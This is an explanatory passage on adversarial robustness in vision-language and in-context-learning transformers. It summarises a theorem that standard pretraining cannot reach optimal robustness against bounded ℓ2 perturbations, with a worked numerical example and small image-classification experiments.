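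Attacks on Δ²LLaVA also look different. Wang and colleagues found that the perturbations sometimes contain readable writing, although the attack only maximises a loss. This suggests that fooling the robust model requires adding something to the picture that is meaningful to people.

### A theorem about standard pretraining

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves that standard pretraining can't produce the best possible robustness in one setting. The model is a transformer that learns in context, meaning it receives labelled examples of a new task as part of its input and then classifies a new point without changing its weights. An attacker may perturb the new point, but not the examples, by a limited ℓ2 (straight-line) distance.

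Each task has two classes. A point's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a mean μ for one class and −μ for the other, and every task rotates the features differently. When the features are uncorrelated, the best classifier under attack gives feature i the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

where λ_i is the feature's variance and τ is a number that is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's budget. Standard pretraining finds the weights for τ = 0, which put great trust in any feature with a small variance, even if its mean is also small and therefore easy for an attacker to cancel.

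Suppose one feature has mean 2 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. The standard weights are 2 and 30, so the classifier puts nearly all its weight on the second, weaker feature. Its average score for the correct class is 2 × 2 + 30 × 0.3 = 13. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can lower any score by about 15, which is 0.5 times the length of the weight vector. The classifier gets 99.98% of clean points right but only 29% of attacked ones. The robust solution has τ ≈ 0.26 and weights of about 1.6 and 1.1, and it gets 98.6% of clean points and 94% of attacked ones right.

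Kumano shows that adversarial pretraining on many such tasks leads the transformer to the robust solution, and its error approaches the lowest possible as the numbers of tasks and examples grow. After standard pretraining, the error stays a fixed amount above that minimum even with infinitely many tasks and examples. This gap disappears only if there is no attack or if all the relevant features have the same variance, since adding τ then scales every weight equally.

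The proof assumes linear attention, which omits the softmax of ordinary transformers, and tasks whose means and variances differ only by a rotation. A small experiment tested six-layer softmax transformers on two-class tasks built from photographs, using classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, the standard model had 78.0% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy, and the adversarially pretrained one had 74.6% and 62.4%. On TinyImageNet, the standard model had 77.4% clean and 27.6% robust accuracy, and the adversarially pretrained one had 67.0% and 52.8%. These results agree in direction with the theorem, although the models are much smaller than CLIP.

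The theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed after pretraining, so it has no bearing on whether adversarial fine-tuning can work. In Kumano's setting, further adversarial training of a standard model would minimise the same loss as adversarial pretraining. The theorem rules out only that a standard model could become optimally robust from clean examples in its input. It establishes that the gap from optimal robustness is positive but does not give its size in practical models.
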